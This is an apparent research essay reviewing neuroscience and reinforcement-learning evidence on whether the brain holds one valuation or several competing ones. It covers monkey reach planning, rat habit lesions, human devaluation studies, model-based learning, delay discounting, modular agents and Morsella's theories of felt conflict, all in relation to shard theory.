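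These results fit a system that considers one reach at a time and switches between them, which is how Sotala's weaker reading describes the whole mind. But Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easier than earlier ones. The monkeys didn't have to memorise anything and were under little time pressure, so they may have had no reason to prepare two reaches at once. Long training on a harder task might also change the premotor cortex so that it can represent both.

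### Evidence since then

Studies of people haven't resolved the dispute. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* argues from brain scans that people can plan several movements at once, up to a limit. *Differential Recruitment of Parietal Cortex during Spatial and Non-spatial Reach Planning* suggests that brain activity for two targets may reflect the targets' locations rather than two plans for reaching them.

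Arakeri, Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Shapes Neural Dynamics in Motor Cortex During Reaching*, trained one monkey to reach left or right, with colours showing how likely each target was. When the monkey was less certain, its premotor activity before a left reach was more like its activity before a right reach, and it could change plans faster. When the less likely target turned out to be correct, the monkey needed to see it for 241 milliseconds to get 90 per cent of its reaches right if the odds had been 75 to 25, and 228 milliseconds if they had been about two to one. At even odds, it needed 207 milliseconds to reach the same accuracy.

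This suggests a third possibility, that the brain holds one weak plan it can easily turn into another. But the researchers recorded the neurons over eight sessions and averaged across trials. If the monkey had a firm plan on some trials but had no plan or had just changed its mind on others, averaging them could also make the activity for left and right look more alike.

*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2026) models an experiment in which monkeys steered a cursor through a maze. Before the monkeys moved, different neurons in the prefrontal cortex represented the first, second and third steps of the route at the same time, while activity in the motor cortex mostly reflected the arm's actual movements. These steps belonged to one plan, so they weren't competing. But if the prefrontal cortex can represent several steps at once, it might also simultaneously hold rival options that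 never reach the motor areas.

The view that the premotor cortex holds several potential reaches at once remains common. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) presents it as established, saying that these reaches coexist until one grows and suppresses the rest. *Disentangling decision uncertainty and motor noise in curved movement trajectories* (2025) treats it as unresolved whether reaches that start between two targets come from competing plans, competing perceptions or a single plan that people update on the way. The second position fits the evidence better, because competition between possible actions is well supported but it is uncertain whether the brain prepares both movements at once.

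### What carries over to values

Shard theorists can reasonably point to this research for a mechanism. The brain can hold actions back, let evidence and reward build support for one of them, and then release it. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) note in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that this can happen without awareness. But the competition between actions usually lasts a fraction of a second, or a few seconds at most, and it has to end because an arm can't move in two directions at once.

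A conflict between career and family can go unresolved for years. Someone may work late on Tuesday and leave early on Wednesday without any circuit having to suppress either value permanently. If work matters more at the office and family matters more at home, the two values may not often favor different actions at the same moment. They would then depend on context but rarely compete directly. When the person does face a single decision, such as whether to take a job abroad, they compare imagined futures over days or weeks, and neither option is a movement that the premotor cortex could keep ready.

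The experiments also involve competing movements more than competing values. In Dekleva and colleagues' task, monkeys earned the same kind of drink for a correct reach to either target, so actions can compete even when values do not. Zhong and colleagues' model combines the expected reward and effort of each reach into one number, its "relative desirability". A brain that compares unlike goods on a single scale, or common currency, could produce that number as easily as a collection of shards could.

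A closer test would give the two reaches different rewards, such as water on the left and food on the right, and then make the animal thirsty. If only the activity for the left reach grew, thirst would be influencing one reach without directly strengthening the other. This still would not show that the brain stores the two values separately, because a single valuation that weights each reward by current need could produce the same result, as with the salt-starved rats.

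## Whether the brain holds one valuation or several

Brain damage is a stricter test than thirst or salt hunger of whether values are partly independent. If damage to one area removes one influence on an animal's choices, and damage to another area removes a different influence, the two influences can't depend entirely on the same mechanism.

### Goals and habits in rats

A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or just because pressing has been rewarded in that box before. Its behaviour looks the same either way until it stops wanting the food. Adams and Dickinson designed the outcome devaluation test to tell the two apart. Experimenters train a rat to press for food, then let it eat that food until it is full, or make it ill after eating it. They return it to the lever but deliver no food, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant.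 If the rat presses less, it must know which food the lever brings and that it no longer wants that food, and psychologists call its pressing goal-directed. If it presses as much as before, they call the pressing a habit.

Rats usually press less after moderate training but carry on after long training. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, review experiments in which damage to either of two areas of the prefrontal cortex changed this pattern:

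| Damaged area | Devaluation after short training | Devaluation after long training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Presses less | Keeps pressing |
| Prelimbic cortex | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing |
| Infralimbic cortex | Presses less | Presses less |

The striatum shows a similar division. Damage to its dorsomedial part makes habits appear early, while rats with damage to the dorsolateral part stay goal-directed even after long training. General impairment might explain the first result, since a weakened brain could lose goal-directed control, the more demanding ability, and fall back on habit, but it can't also explain the second.

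Temporarily switching off the infralimbic cortex also disrupts habits that rats already have. Dolan and Dayan think both kinds of control probably develop together and compete in a healthy animal. The table simplifies the anatomy. Prelimbic damage abolishes goal-directed pressing only if it occurs before training, so rats seem to need the area to learn about goals but not to act on them. Researchers also disagree about which part of a primate's brain corresponds to the rat's infralimbic cortex. *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* (2025) reports that inflaming the dorsomedial striatum had the opposite effect to destroying it. The rats stayed goal-directed after training that normally produces habits, though they also worked harder for food in general.

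The lesion results are the best evidence for separate systems in the control of behaviour, but they separate two ways of pursuing the same thing, while shard theorists divide values by subject, such as juice, friends or family. A plan to get food and a habit of pressing a lever for food would both belong to one food shard, because the same rewards built them.

### Five attempts to create a habit in people

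In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people behave like the rats. Volunteers pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they wanted no more of it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not.

The study had only 31 participants, and it was the only one to show that longer training makes people's behaviour less flexible. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to produce the effect, the last two of them close copies of Tricomi's experiment:

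| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press keys for M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
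| Press keys for M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

The researchers devalued outcomes by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist, removing one earphone, announcing that some coins had become worthless, or letting people eat their fill. People adjusted well every time. In the shock experiment, they responded 74 per cent less to the signal for the disconnected wrist and only 2 per cent less to the other signal. Longer training did not reliably make people less flexible in any experiment. In the last three, the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference as if it did. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect (*p* = 0.062), but the people in it with the most training were, if anything, more flexible than those with a moderate amount.

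These failures don't show that people lack habits. In one diary study, new habits took an average of 66 days to form, while the longest training in these experiments lasted three days. Habits may also have formed but gone undetected, because healthy adults in a quiet laboratory can easily override them. The test can't distinguish strong habits from weak goal-directed control, since both make people keep responding for things they no longer want. De Wit and colleagues therefore suggest that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who do poorly on such tests, have weaker control rather than stronger habits. The cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn had formed their habit over years, but they hadn't been randomly assigned to it.

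Later attempts to induce habits in people have been more successful. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the training into a phone game that people played in everyday life, and longer training did make players less sensitive to devaluation. But the keenest players, who had collected the most rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed, which is the opposite of what we would expect if every reward strengthened the action. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responses after about an hour of training, though the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment and 30 per cent in another.

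Some psychologists doubt that people have a separate habit system. They point to experiments in which people learn that a symbol goes with a certain reward and, separately, that pressing a button earns that reward. Seeing the symbol then makes people press the button more, even though they have never pressed it with the symbol in view. In an earlier brain-imaging study, the symbol kept its effect after people had eaten their fill of the reward, which seemed to suggest that a system with no access to current values was responsible. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, repeated the test with 41 people and three invented currencies. Once people learned that one currency was worthless, its symbol no longer made them press.

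Eder and colleagues had expected the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area linked to effortful control, to become more active as people held back an automatic urge. Instead, activity fell both there and in the putamen, which other studies associate with habit. The symbol's influence may therefore have depended on the currency's value all along, leaving no urge to hold back. Making money worthless devalues it more thoroughly than a full stomach devalues food, which could explain why the earlier study found otherwise.

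### Two ways to learn from reward

Theorists often explain the difference between goals and habits using two methods of learning. In model-based learning, an agent uses its world model to predict an action's outcome and how good that outcome will be. In model-free learning, the agent stores a single number for each action and adjusts it after each result.

Suppose someone has had many good lunches at one café, so the stored value of going there is 1, while a second café has a value of 0.5. A friend then says that the first café has lost its cook and the food is now worthless. A model-based learner predicts a lunch worth 0 and goes to the second café that day. A model-free learner changes the stored value only after eating there. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the same learning rate as in the juice example, four bad lunches reduce the value from 1 to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41. The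 model-free learner therefore changes cafés only after the fourth, when the value falls below 0.5, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing.

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that separates the two methods without devaluation. In each trial of this "two-step task", people make two choices. In a typical version, choosing left at the first step leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and choosing right reverses these odds. Each screen offers two more options, whose chances of paying out drift slowly, so people have to keep learning.

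Model-free and model-based learners respond differently after choosing left, landing on the blue screen against the odds, and winning. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again because left was followed by a reward, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose right because right leads to blue more often. If the win raises the value of the blue screen to 0.7 and pink stays at 0.5, left is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56 and right is worth 0.64.

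People's choices showed both influences. The researchers then measured activity in the ventral striatum, which earlier work had linked to model-free prediction errors. The signal there reflected both kinds of prediction, in about the same proportions as people's choices did. If model-free learning had a separate system, the signal should not have depended on the odds of reaching each screen. Dopamine in rats shows a similar mixture. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a cue for food released less dopamine after rats had eaten their fill, even though the cue and the food had not been paired since. A purely model-free signal would have needed more pairings to change.

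Later work has made the two-step results harder to interpret. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that some model-free strategies produce choices that look model-based. Planning can also be mistaken for model-free learning. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave people a story about magic carpets that explained every part of the task, and their participants relied mostly on model-based learning. They argue, according to *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, that people who seem model-free have probably misunderstood the task or are planning with a wrong model of it. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that people also had little reason to plan in the original version, because planning hardly increased their winnings.

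It is also doubtful that the task measures habit. In the studies that de Wit and colleagues reviewed, people who relied more on model-based learning were more flexible after devaluation, but their model-free scores did not predict flexibility. In the phone-game study, model-free learning was instead associated with goal-directed behaviour.

The task is still popular. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) found that people with alcohol use disorder showed the usual mixture of model-based and model-free learning. Their average weight on model-based learning was 0.63, where 1 would mean no model-free influence, and the weight had no significant relation to the severity of their disorder. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026) uses a version with spaceships and aliens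 in which participants know the structure beforehand, which should reduce misunderstandings. All this makes the case for two learning systems a good deal weaker in people than in rats, where the lesion evidence still stands.

### One signal or two for impatience

Many people would take $20 today over $25 in a month, yet prefer $25 in thirteen months to $20 in twelve. A simple explanation is that one part of the brain values only immediate rewards, while another also values later ones. McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004) looked for such a division in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*. According to Diagnostic Imaging, 14 volunteers in a scanner chose between gift certificates worth $5 to $40, and could get a larger one by waiting two to six weeks.

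Areas connected with the dopamine system were more active when one option was available immediately. The lateral prefrontal cortex and posterior parietal cortex were equally active whatever the delay. People tended to choose the later reward when these two areas were more active relative to the dopamine-related ones. McClure and colleagues concluded that people have two valuation systems and that their choices depend on which is more active.

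People usually value a reward more when it is immediate. If someone regards $20 in a month as equivalent to $15 now, a single system that tracks value will respond more strongly to $20 today than to $20 in a month, so it will look like a system for immediate rewards.

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, designed an experiment to avoid this problem. They measured how steeply each person's valuation of money fell with delay, then scanned ten people whose patience was stable across sessions but differed greatly from person to person. The immediate option was always $20, while the delayed option varied in amount and delay, so any change in brain activity from trial to trial had to come from the delayed reward.

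Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex tracked how much each person valued the delayed reward. As the delay grew, this activity fell more sharply in impatient people than in patient ones. McClure and colleagues had assigned much the same areas to immediate rewards. If these areas responded only to immediate rewards, their activity should not have differed between a one-month delay and a six-month delay.

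This result favours a single signal, at least in those areas. It doesn't explain what the lateral prefrontal cortex contributes, and two systems could still feed into one signal, as both kinds of learning seem to do in the two-step task. *Neural Correlates of Delay Discounting in the Light of Brain Imaging* (2023) found that comparable experiments in the wider literature often implicate different areas, or the same areas for different reasons.

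The brain may separate rewards from costs more clearly than it separates the present from the future. In *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* (2022), activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked the value of delayed rewards. Activity in the anterior insula tracked the cost of delayed effort, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex responded to both. Someone who puts off a tax return may therefore be using partly separate estimates of the refund and the work.

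### The case for a common currency

A shopper with $5 can buy either a sandwich or a bunch of flowers, so the brain must have some way of choosing between unlike things. Economists usually assume that people place every option on one scale. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) explains that consistent choice requires such a scale, so neuroscientists were excited to find brain activity that seemed to match it.

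The main candidate for a single valuation system is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) lists findings that activity there reflects how much people value money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. In one study, people traded money for a look at attractive faces, and activity in part of this region tracked each person's rate of exchange. In monkeys, single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond according to the value of the juices on offer.

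Interfering with the region gives less consistent results. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can leave people apathetic and indecisive, according to *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), and electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that rats chose normally with part of the region switched off. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa defend the region's role in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022). Value signals also appear in the striatum and thalamus, and interfering with those areas changes choices too, as *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) points out, so a common currency, if there is one, probably isn't confined to one place.

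### Whether the brain computes value at all

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can work out values when it has to, but doubt that it usually does. By "value" they mean a number that each option has independently of the others, on a single scale for all goods. Choosing between an orange and a car doesn't require such numbers, because a thirsty person wants the orange and a person with somewhere to go wants the car. People looking for a flat could compare rents first and consider size only if the rents are similar. Such shortcuts can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as people sometimes do. This would be impossible if each option had one fixed number.

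Honeybee swarms can choose good nest sites without any bee calculating a site's overall value. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to a swarm, such as size and exposure to wind. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and badly, then recruits other bees if the site seems good enough. Competing sites gain supporters until one wins. An observer would find that the number of bees supporting a site correlates with its quality, although no bee has calculated that quality. Hayden and Niv suspect that many "value signals" in the brain are correlates of this kind.

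They also question the recordings. In a 1999 study of monkeys, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That looks more like a preference between two options than the value of one option by itself. Other studies found steadier responses. But some neurons in the area fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to it. This pattern could arise if the neurons encode which reward is coming rather than how good it is.

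Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If a neuron's response represents value, two cues that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce the same response as one cue that promises 0.2. The combination should be new to the animal, so that the animal can't have learned a separate response to it. In 2021 they knew of no experiment that had run this test.

Their alternative is that the brain learns directly which actions to take. In actor-critic algorithms, the "critic" predicts how much reward a situation will bring, and the "actor" adjusts its tendency towards each action depending on whether the result beat that prediction. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor's tendencies may end up at 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then gets as much juice as possible, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better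 than the first.

An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues fits this account. People learned to choose the better of two options that sometimes brought a reward, and the better of two that sometimes brought a punishment. Later they chose between the worse option from the reward pair and the better option from the punishment pair. They tended to choose the option from the punishment pair, which they were used to choosing, although it was worth less.

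The actor resembles a shard as Turner describes it, because past reward has shaped its tendency towards certain actions, and that tendency is not a prediction of reward. But even without a common currency, the brain need not hold several valuations, since one actor could learn every tendency a person has. The critic also has to add up different kinds of reward to predict their total, so learning still requires some common scale, as Hayden and Niv partly acknowledge.

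### Agents made of several learners

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, used a simulation to explore why an animal might have several valuations even if one would do. They compared agents that had a single valuation with agents that had several. Each agent moved around a grid in which four resources were concentrated in different places. It had four internal levels, like blood sugar or water, which fell steadily unless it stood near the matching resource. Its task was to keep all four close to 5.

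One version was a single neural network with one reward for the overall state of the agent's needs. The other had four networks, each with a reward for one need only. Both versions had the same total number of adjustable connections. At each step the four networks scored every possible move, and the agent added up the scores for each move and usually took the one with the highest total. Suppose the food network scores left, up and right at 3, 2 and 0, and the water network scores them at 0, 2 and 3. Up has the highest total, 4, though neither network scores it highest.

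The single learner needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The four-part agent did as well or better with almost none, because whenever one network's preference prevailed, the others got data from parts of the grid they wouldn't have led the agent to. It also settled near its targets sooner. Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20. The single learner then had trouble controlling the other three and did not clearly recover, while the four-part agent handled the change well. A longer paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found similar advantages in various environments and reported that the modular design also handled a growing number of needs better. It suggests that these advantages may explain why people have so often described themselves as having "multiple selves".

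Part of the result after the disturbance may come from how the single learner's reward was calculated. Its reward was the fall, from one step to the next, in

*D* = √(Σ(5 − *h*ᵢ)⁴)

where *h*ᵢ is the level of need *i*. If one need rises from 3 to 4 while the others are at 5, *D* falls from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3. With another need stuck at 20, *D* falls only from 225.04 to 225.00, and the same improvement earns about 0.03. The single learner had therefore lost nearly all its incentive to look after the remaining needs. In the four-part agent, only the network for the stuck need stopped earning rewards, and the other three were rewarded as before. A single learner whose reward simply added up the four squared gaps would have kept its incentive.

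Even a perfectly fair comparison would show only that a design is useful, not that evolution produced it. Real needs interact, as when eating salty food makes an animal thirsty, and a brain has to grow from genes and run on limited energy. A poorer design can also persist because there is no easy evolutionary route to a better one. Dulberg and colleagues built in the four networks from the start, one for each need. Shard theory requires separate values to form on their own from one learning process, which the simulation didn't test.

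Adding the scores also requires the four networks to use comparable units. The agent therefore has several valuations while it learns and a common currency when it acts. The brain could work the same way, in which case both sides of the dispute would be partly right. Millidge and colleagues, whose model of the salt experiment also learns a separate value for each kind of reward, predict that individual dopamine neurons should respond more to errors about some kinds of reward than others. If every neuron instead signaled the same overall error, separate learning would be much less likely.

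### How many systems there are

The best-supported division is between goal-directed action and habit, and even that is well established only in rats. Inborn needs such as salt hunger add a few partly separate influences, and the brain seems to treat effort and punishment somewhat differently from reward. These divisions overlap, since an animal can pursue salt by habit or by plan, so an exact count would mean little. But the total is closer to ten than to the hundreds of shards that a lifetime of varied rewards could produce.

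That gap doesn't refute shard theory, because lesions reveal shared machinery but not everything it has learned. A single habit system could store thousands of habits, and experimenters can extinguish one without erasing the rest. Shards could likewise be separate entries in a few common systems. This is a much weaker kind of independence, and it was present in the simple learner in the juice example, which kept a list of cue strengths and used one rule to update them. Lesions that abolish goal-directed action do so whether a rat is working for pellets or sugar water. If a person's concerns for family and work depend on the same circuits in this way, damage should weaken both, and only learning should be able to change one without the other.

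## Why some conflicts are felt and others are not

Most people have felt pulled towards two incompatible actions at once, which looks like direct evidence of competing subsystems. The nervous system also settles many conflicts that nobody notices. Ezequiel Morsella (2005) tried to explain why people feel some conflicts and not others in *The Function of Phenomenal States*. Morsella's supramodular interaction theory describes how several independent systems in one brain share one body, and what consciousness contributes. "Consciousness" here means experience of any kind, including pain or the smell of smoke.

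Morsella's main example of an unnoticed conflict is the McGurk effect. People watch a face mouthing "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba", and they hear "da". The brain combines the conflicting sight and sound into a compromise, and people are aware only of the result. In contrast, someone carrying a scorching plate to the dinner table feels both an urge to drop the plate and an urge to hold on and save the food. They are not aware of what resolves this conflict, and the outcome appears only in what they do.

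Complexity does not explain why people feel some conflicts and not others. The pupils respond to light, arousal and the distance of whatever a person is looking at, and they match each other in size, all without awareness. Combining different senses doesn't always require consciousness either, since the brain combines sight and sound unconsciously in the McGurk effect. Saying that people consciously control the plate but not their pupils only restates the difference.

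### Systems with a single concern

Psychologists use "module" for a mechanism that does one narrow job, such as detecting motion. Morsella's response systems are larger. Each combines the output of many modules (hence "supramodular") and serves a single concern. The instrumental system determines how to act on the world, such as how to grip a cup or open a door. It handles a piece of food in much the same way whether the person is hungry or full. Several incentive systems motivate the person to act or to hold back. One deals with avoiding injury, and others with air, food, water, sleep and warmth.

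On this view, the McGurk effect takes place within one system, because sight and sound both help the instrumental system to work out what the speaker said. The hot plate brings the system that avoids injury into conflict with the one that seeks food.

Morsella describes the systems as encapsulated, meaning that none of them can use information from the others. Someone who runs barefoot over hot desert sand to reach water feels as much pain as if there were no water. Someone trapped under ice feels an urge to breathe in, though that would drown them. People can stop their muscles from acting on the urge for a while, but they can't switch it off.

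The runner's pain is weak evidence for separate systems. A single system that weighed pain against water would still register the pain, because pain counts against an action even when the action is worth taking overall. The urge to breathe in is better evidence. A unified agent that knew it was underwater might be distressed by the lack of air, but it would have no reason to feel drawn to inhale. The urge shows one part of the mind failing to use information held in another, which was one of the tests for separate subsystems. But the urge involves no planning, so it looks more like an inborn drive than a subagent with its own beliefs.

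### Why muscles matter

The conflicts that people feel all involve skeletal muscle. In digestion, for example, people are aware of chewing and of needing the toilet, but not of what the stomach and intestines do in between, using smooth muscle. Morsella generalises this as the principle of parallel responses into skeletal muscle (PRISM), according to which a system's tendencies reach consciousness if they could ever conflict with plans for moving the skeletal muscles.

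Some conflicts are felt because several systems need the same muscles, which can usually do only one thing at a time, and not because of anything in the muscle tissue itself. By contrast, our ancestors never had to control their pupil size to get food or avoid pain, so the pupil reflex could run independently of other systems.

Morsella's central hypothesis is that consciousness allows response systems to influence an action together, though each could still act alone without it. A person can pull a hand off a hot stove before being aware of the heat, but can keep it there only while conscious. Poehlman, Jantz and Morsella (2012), in *Adaptive Skeletal Muscle Action Requires Anticipation and “Conscious Broadcasting”*, distinguish three kinds of combination. The brain can join several sensations into one perception, and it can link a perception to a response, both unconsciously. In some experiments,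 people pressed the correct one of two buttons after a signal they couldn't consciously see. The third kind occurs when two responses compete for the same muscles, as when a swimmer holds her breath, and only this kind is supposed to need consciousness. *The olfactory system as the gateway to the neural correlates of consciousness* adds the condition that either response would normally be strong enough to affect behaviour by itself.

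The words "could ever" make PRISM very broad. Seeing yellow qualifies because it can help someone choose ripe fruit, even when they are only looking at the sun. Almost anything a person perceives might affect some movement, so PRISM is of little use for predicting which perceptions become conscious. It is more useful for predicting what should stay unconscious, which makes conflicts confined to the gut or the pupils the best tests of it.

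### A frame that doesn't choose

Morsella, Godwin and colleagues (2016), in *Homing in on consciousness in the nervous system*, developed these ideas into passive frame theory. In their example, a simple creature resting in a warm cave smells smoke. It is conscious of the warmth, the smell and the sight of the way out at the same time, and none of these can alter the others, so the smoke doesn't make the cave feel any less warm. Unconscious mechanisms that control the muscles respond to all of these together, and the creature leaves, hesitantly, because the tendency to leave is stronger than the tendency to stay.

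Consciousness is a frame because these mechanisms select an action based on everything in it. If the smell were missing, nothing else could take its place and the creature would stay. The frame is passive because it presents options without choosing between them. Morsella and colleagues compare it to an interpreter for two people who are arguing. The two people couldn't argue without the interpreter, but the interpreter can't settle the argument.

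The theory's explanation of how a conscious option becomes a movement comes from a nineteenth-century idea that William James made popular. Imagining the result of a movement tends to produce the movement, unless the person also has an incompatible result in mind. Someone who pictures their finger bending will bend it unless they are also picturing it staying still. The Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, creates this kind of conflict. If the word "RED" appears in blue ink, the habit of reading it competes with the instruction to say "blue".

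Brain stimulation suggests that feeling an urge and making a movement are separate processes. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported that stimulating patients' parietal cortex gave them an urge to move, and that a stronger current made them believe they had moved when they hadn't. Stimulating the premotor cortex made the patients move, but they believed they had not. A 1991 study is an exception, because a weak current in a frontal area produced an urge and a stronger one moved the same part of the body. Morsella and colleagues suggest that the frontal area had passed a signal to perceptual areas, which then produced the urge.

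### Holding two intentions at once

In *The Essence of Conscious Conflict* (2009), Morsella, Jeremy Gray, Stephen Krieger and John Bargh tested whether incompatible intentions change what people experience even if they don't move. They trained participants to notice the feeling of being about to make a mistake. The participants then stayed still while intending either to make compatible movements or to move both left and right, and rated the change in their awareness on an eight-point scale. Ratings averaged 4.5 for incompatible movements and 2 for compatible ones, according to San Francisco State University's *Consciousness is the brain's Wi-Fi, resolving competing requests, study suggests* (2009). The effect was equally strong for arms and fingers, but did not occur with a conflict involving smooth muscle.

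The smooth-muscle comparison matters because, as Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out, without it the results would show only that conflict in general feels different from no conflict. But a fair comparison is hard to make, because people can't directly intend to widen a pupil the way they can intend to move a finger left. The conditions may therefore have differed in whether people had two conflicting intentions at all, as well as in the type of muscle.

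Participants might also have guessed what the researchers expected, since intending to move left and right at once is obviously likely to cause mistakes. A related experiment makes this less likely. Participants rated how much difficulty and competition they felt during tasks like the Stroop task. Their ratings followed a similar pattern whether they answered aloud or silently, and few worked out what was causing the feeling.

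Researchers also scanned the brains of 14 people during the finger task, after using the Stroop task to teach them to notice the urge to make an error. Incompatible intentions again produced higher ratings. The researchers looked mainly at areas associated with urges to act and with self-control, including the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. The feeling of conflict was consistently related to activity in the left postcentral gyrus, which receives signals about touch and position from the right side of the body.

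This fits passive frame theory, which connects consciousness with perceptual areas more than with executive ones. A simpler explanation is that people who intend to move a finger both ways may slightly tense opposing muscles and feel the tension. That could also explain the smooth-muscle result, because people get little sensation from their pupils. With only 14 participants, the scans can't distinguish between these explanations, but recording muscle activity during the task might.

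*Introspection about backward crosstalk in dual-task performance* describes a study by Questienne, Atas and colleagues that did record muscle activity, in a different task. Hidden signals sometimes prompted people to respond with the wrong hand. People reported a stronger urge to make a mistake when they took longer to respond, and this relationship was much steeper on trials where muscles in the wrong hand had become active. The feeling therefore seems to reflect real competition between responses.

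In these recordings, the wrong response had on some trials reached the muscles before the person gave the right one. This also bears on whether two incompatible actions can be under way at once, which the studies of reaching in monkeys left uncertain. But both responses served the same aim, as in the monkeys' task, so only the movements were competing.

The 2009 experiment has a similar limitation. Intentions to move left and right both belong to the instrumental system, and in the original theory, processes within one system can interact unconsciously. The experiment therefore tests PRISM, but not the claim that consciousness brings together systems with different concerns. To test that claim, researchers would need to set thirst against pain, for example by having thirsty people drink painfully cold water.

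### Whether a conflict has to be felt to have an effect

If people usually adjust only to conflicts they feel, that would suggest the feeling helps cause the adjustment. In the Stroop task, a clash between a word and its ink color slows people down, but it slows them less if the previous trial also contained a clash. Suppose a clash slows people by 80 milliseconds after a trial without one and by 50 after a trial with one. The 30-millisecond difference measures how much people have adjusted. Since 2001, most researchers have thought that competition between responses triggers this adjustment directly.

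Abrahamse and Braem (2015), in *Experience a conflict*, discuss a challenge to this view by Kobe Desender, Filip Van Opstal and Eva Van den Bussche. In their 2014 study, people responded to an arrow shown just after a hidden arrow that could point the other way. After each response, they reported whether they had felt a conflict. They adjusted only after trials on which they had felt one. Desender and colleagues concluded that the experience of conflict causes the adjustment, not the competition between responses by itself.

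An earlier experiment seems to contradict Desender and colleagues. In *Unconsciously Triggered Conflict Adaptation*, van Gaal, Lamme and Ridderinkhof (2010) also used hidden signals to set up conflicts, and people adjusted to the conflicts whether the signals were easy or hard to see. But van Gaal and colleagues varied whether people could see what caused the conflict, while Desender and colleagues asked whether people felt it. A person can feel a conflict without having seen its cause, and if van Gaal's participants did, both results could be right.

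Desender's finding fits a secondary role that Morsella gives to consciousness. In this role, feeling the strain of a conflict lets people learn how demanding a plan is, so they can choose an easier one next time, such as putting on an oven glove. The finding does not test Morsella's main claim, which is about the action itself, not what people do afterwards.

In the same study, the two arrows sometimes pointed in opposite directions but the person felt no conflict, and usually still gave the right answer. If PRISM applies to any two competing movements, people should have felt those conflicts too. Morsella could reply that both responses belonged to the instrumental system, which can settle its own conflicts unconsciously. But then people in the 2009 experiment needn't have felt anything either, so its positive result would no longer strongly support the theory.

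### Conflicts the body settles unconsciously

Salivary glands make a good test case because they are subject to much the same conflict as muscles. A hungry hunter who found a fresh kill guarded by a leopard would feel torn between approaching out of hunger and staying back out of fear. Hunger also makes the mouth water, while fear makes it dry. The glands can produce only one amount of saliva at a time, yet nobody feels torn about how much to produce. If the body can combine hunger and fear at the glands without a felt conflict, why would it need consciousness to combine them at the muscles?

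PRISM correctly predicts that people won't feel a conflict over saliva. The sight of food is conscious and affects the glands, but this doesn't contradict the theory. Poehlman and colleagues explain that it covers which kinds of combination need consciousness, not everything that can be conscious. But this doesn't explain why the solution that works for glands wouldn't also work for muscles. One possible reason is that a gland can compromise by producing a moderate amount of saliva, while a person holding a plate must either drop it or hold on. Still, all-or-nothing choices don't obviously need consciousness, since the basal ganglia can settle them without it.

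Morsella accepts that evolution could have coordinated the systems in another way, and claims only that in humans it happened to use consciousness. Passive frame theory goes further towards answering the objection, because it already treats the selection of an action as unconscious. Poehlman and colleagues add that people whose basal ganglia aren't working still seem to have basic consciousness, as we would expect if feeling a conflict and settling it are separate processes. But the more that unconscious mechanisms do, the less clear it is what the conscious frame adds. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige conclude from the basal ganglia only that competition isn't enough by itself to make something conscious, though it could still be necessary.

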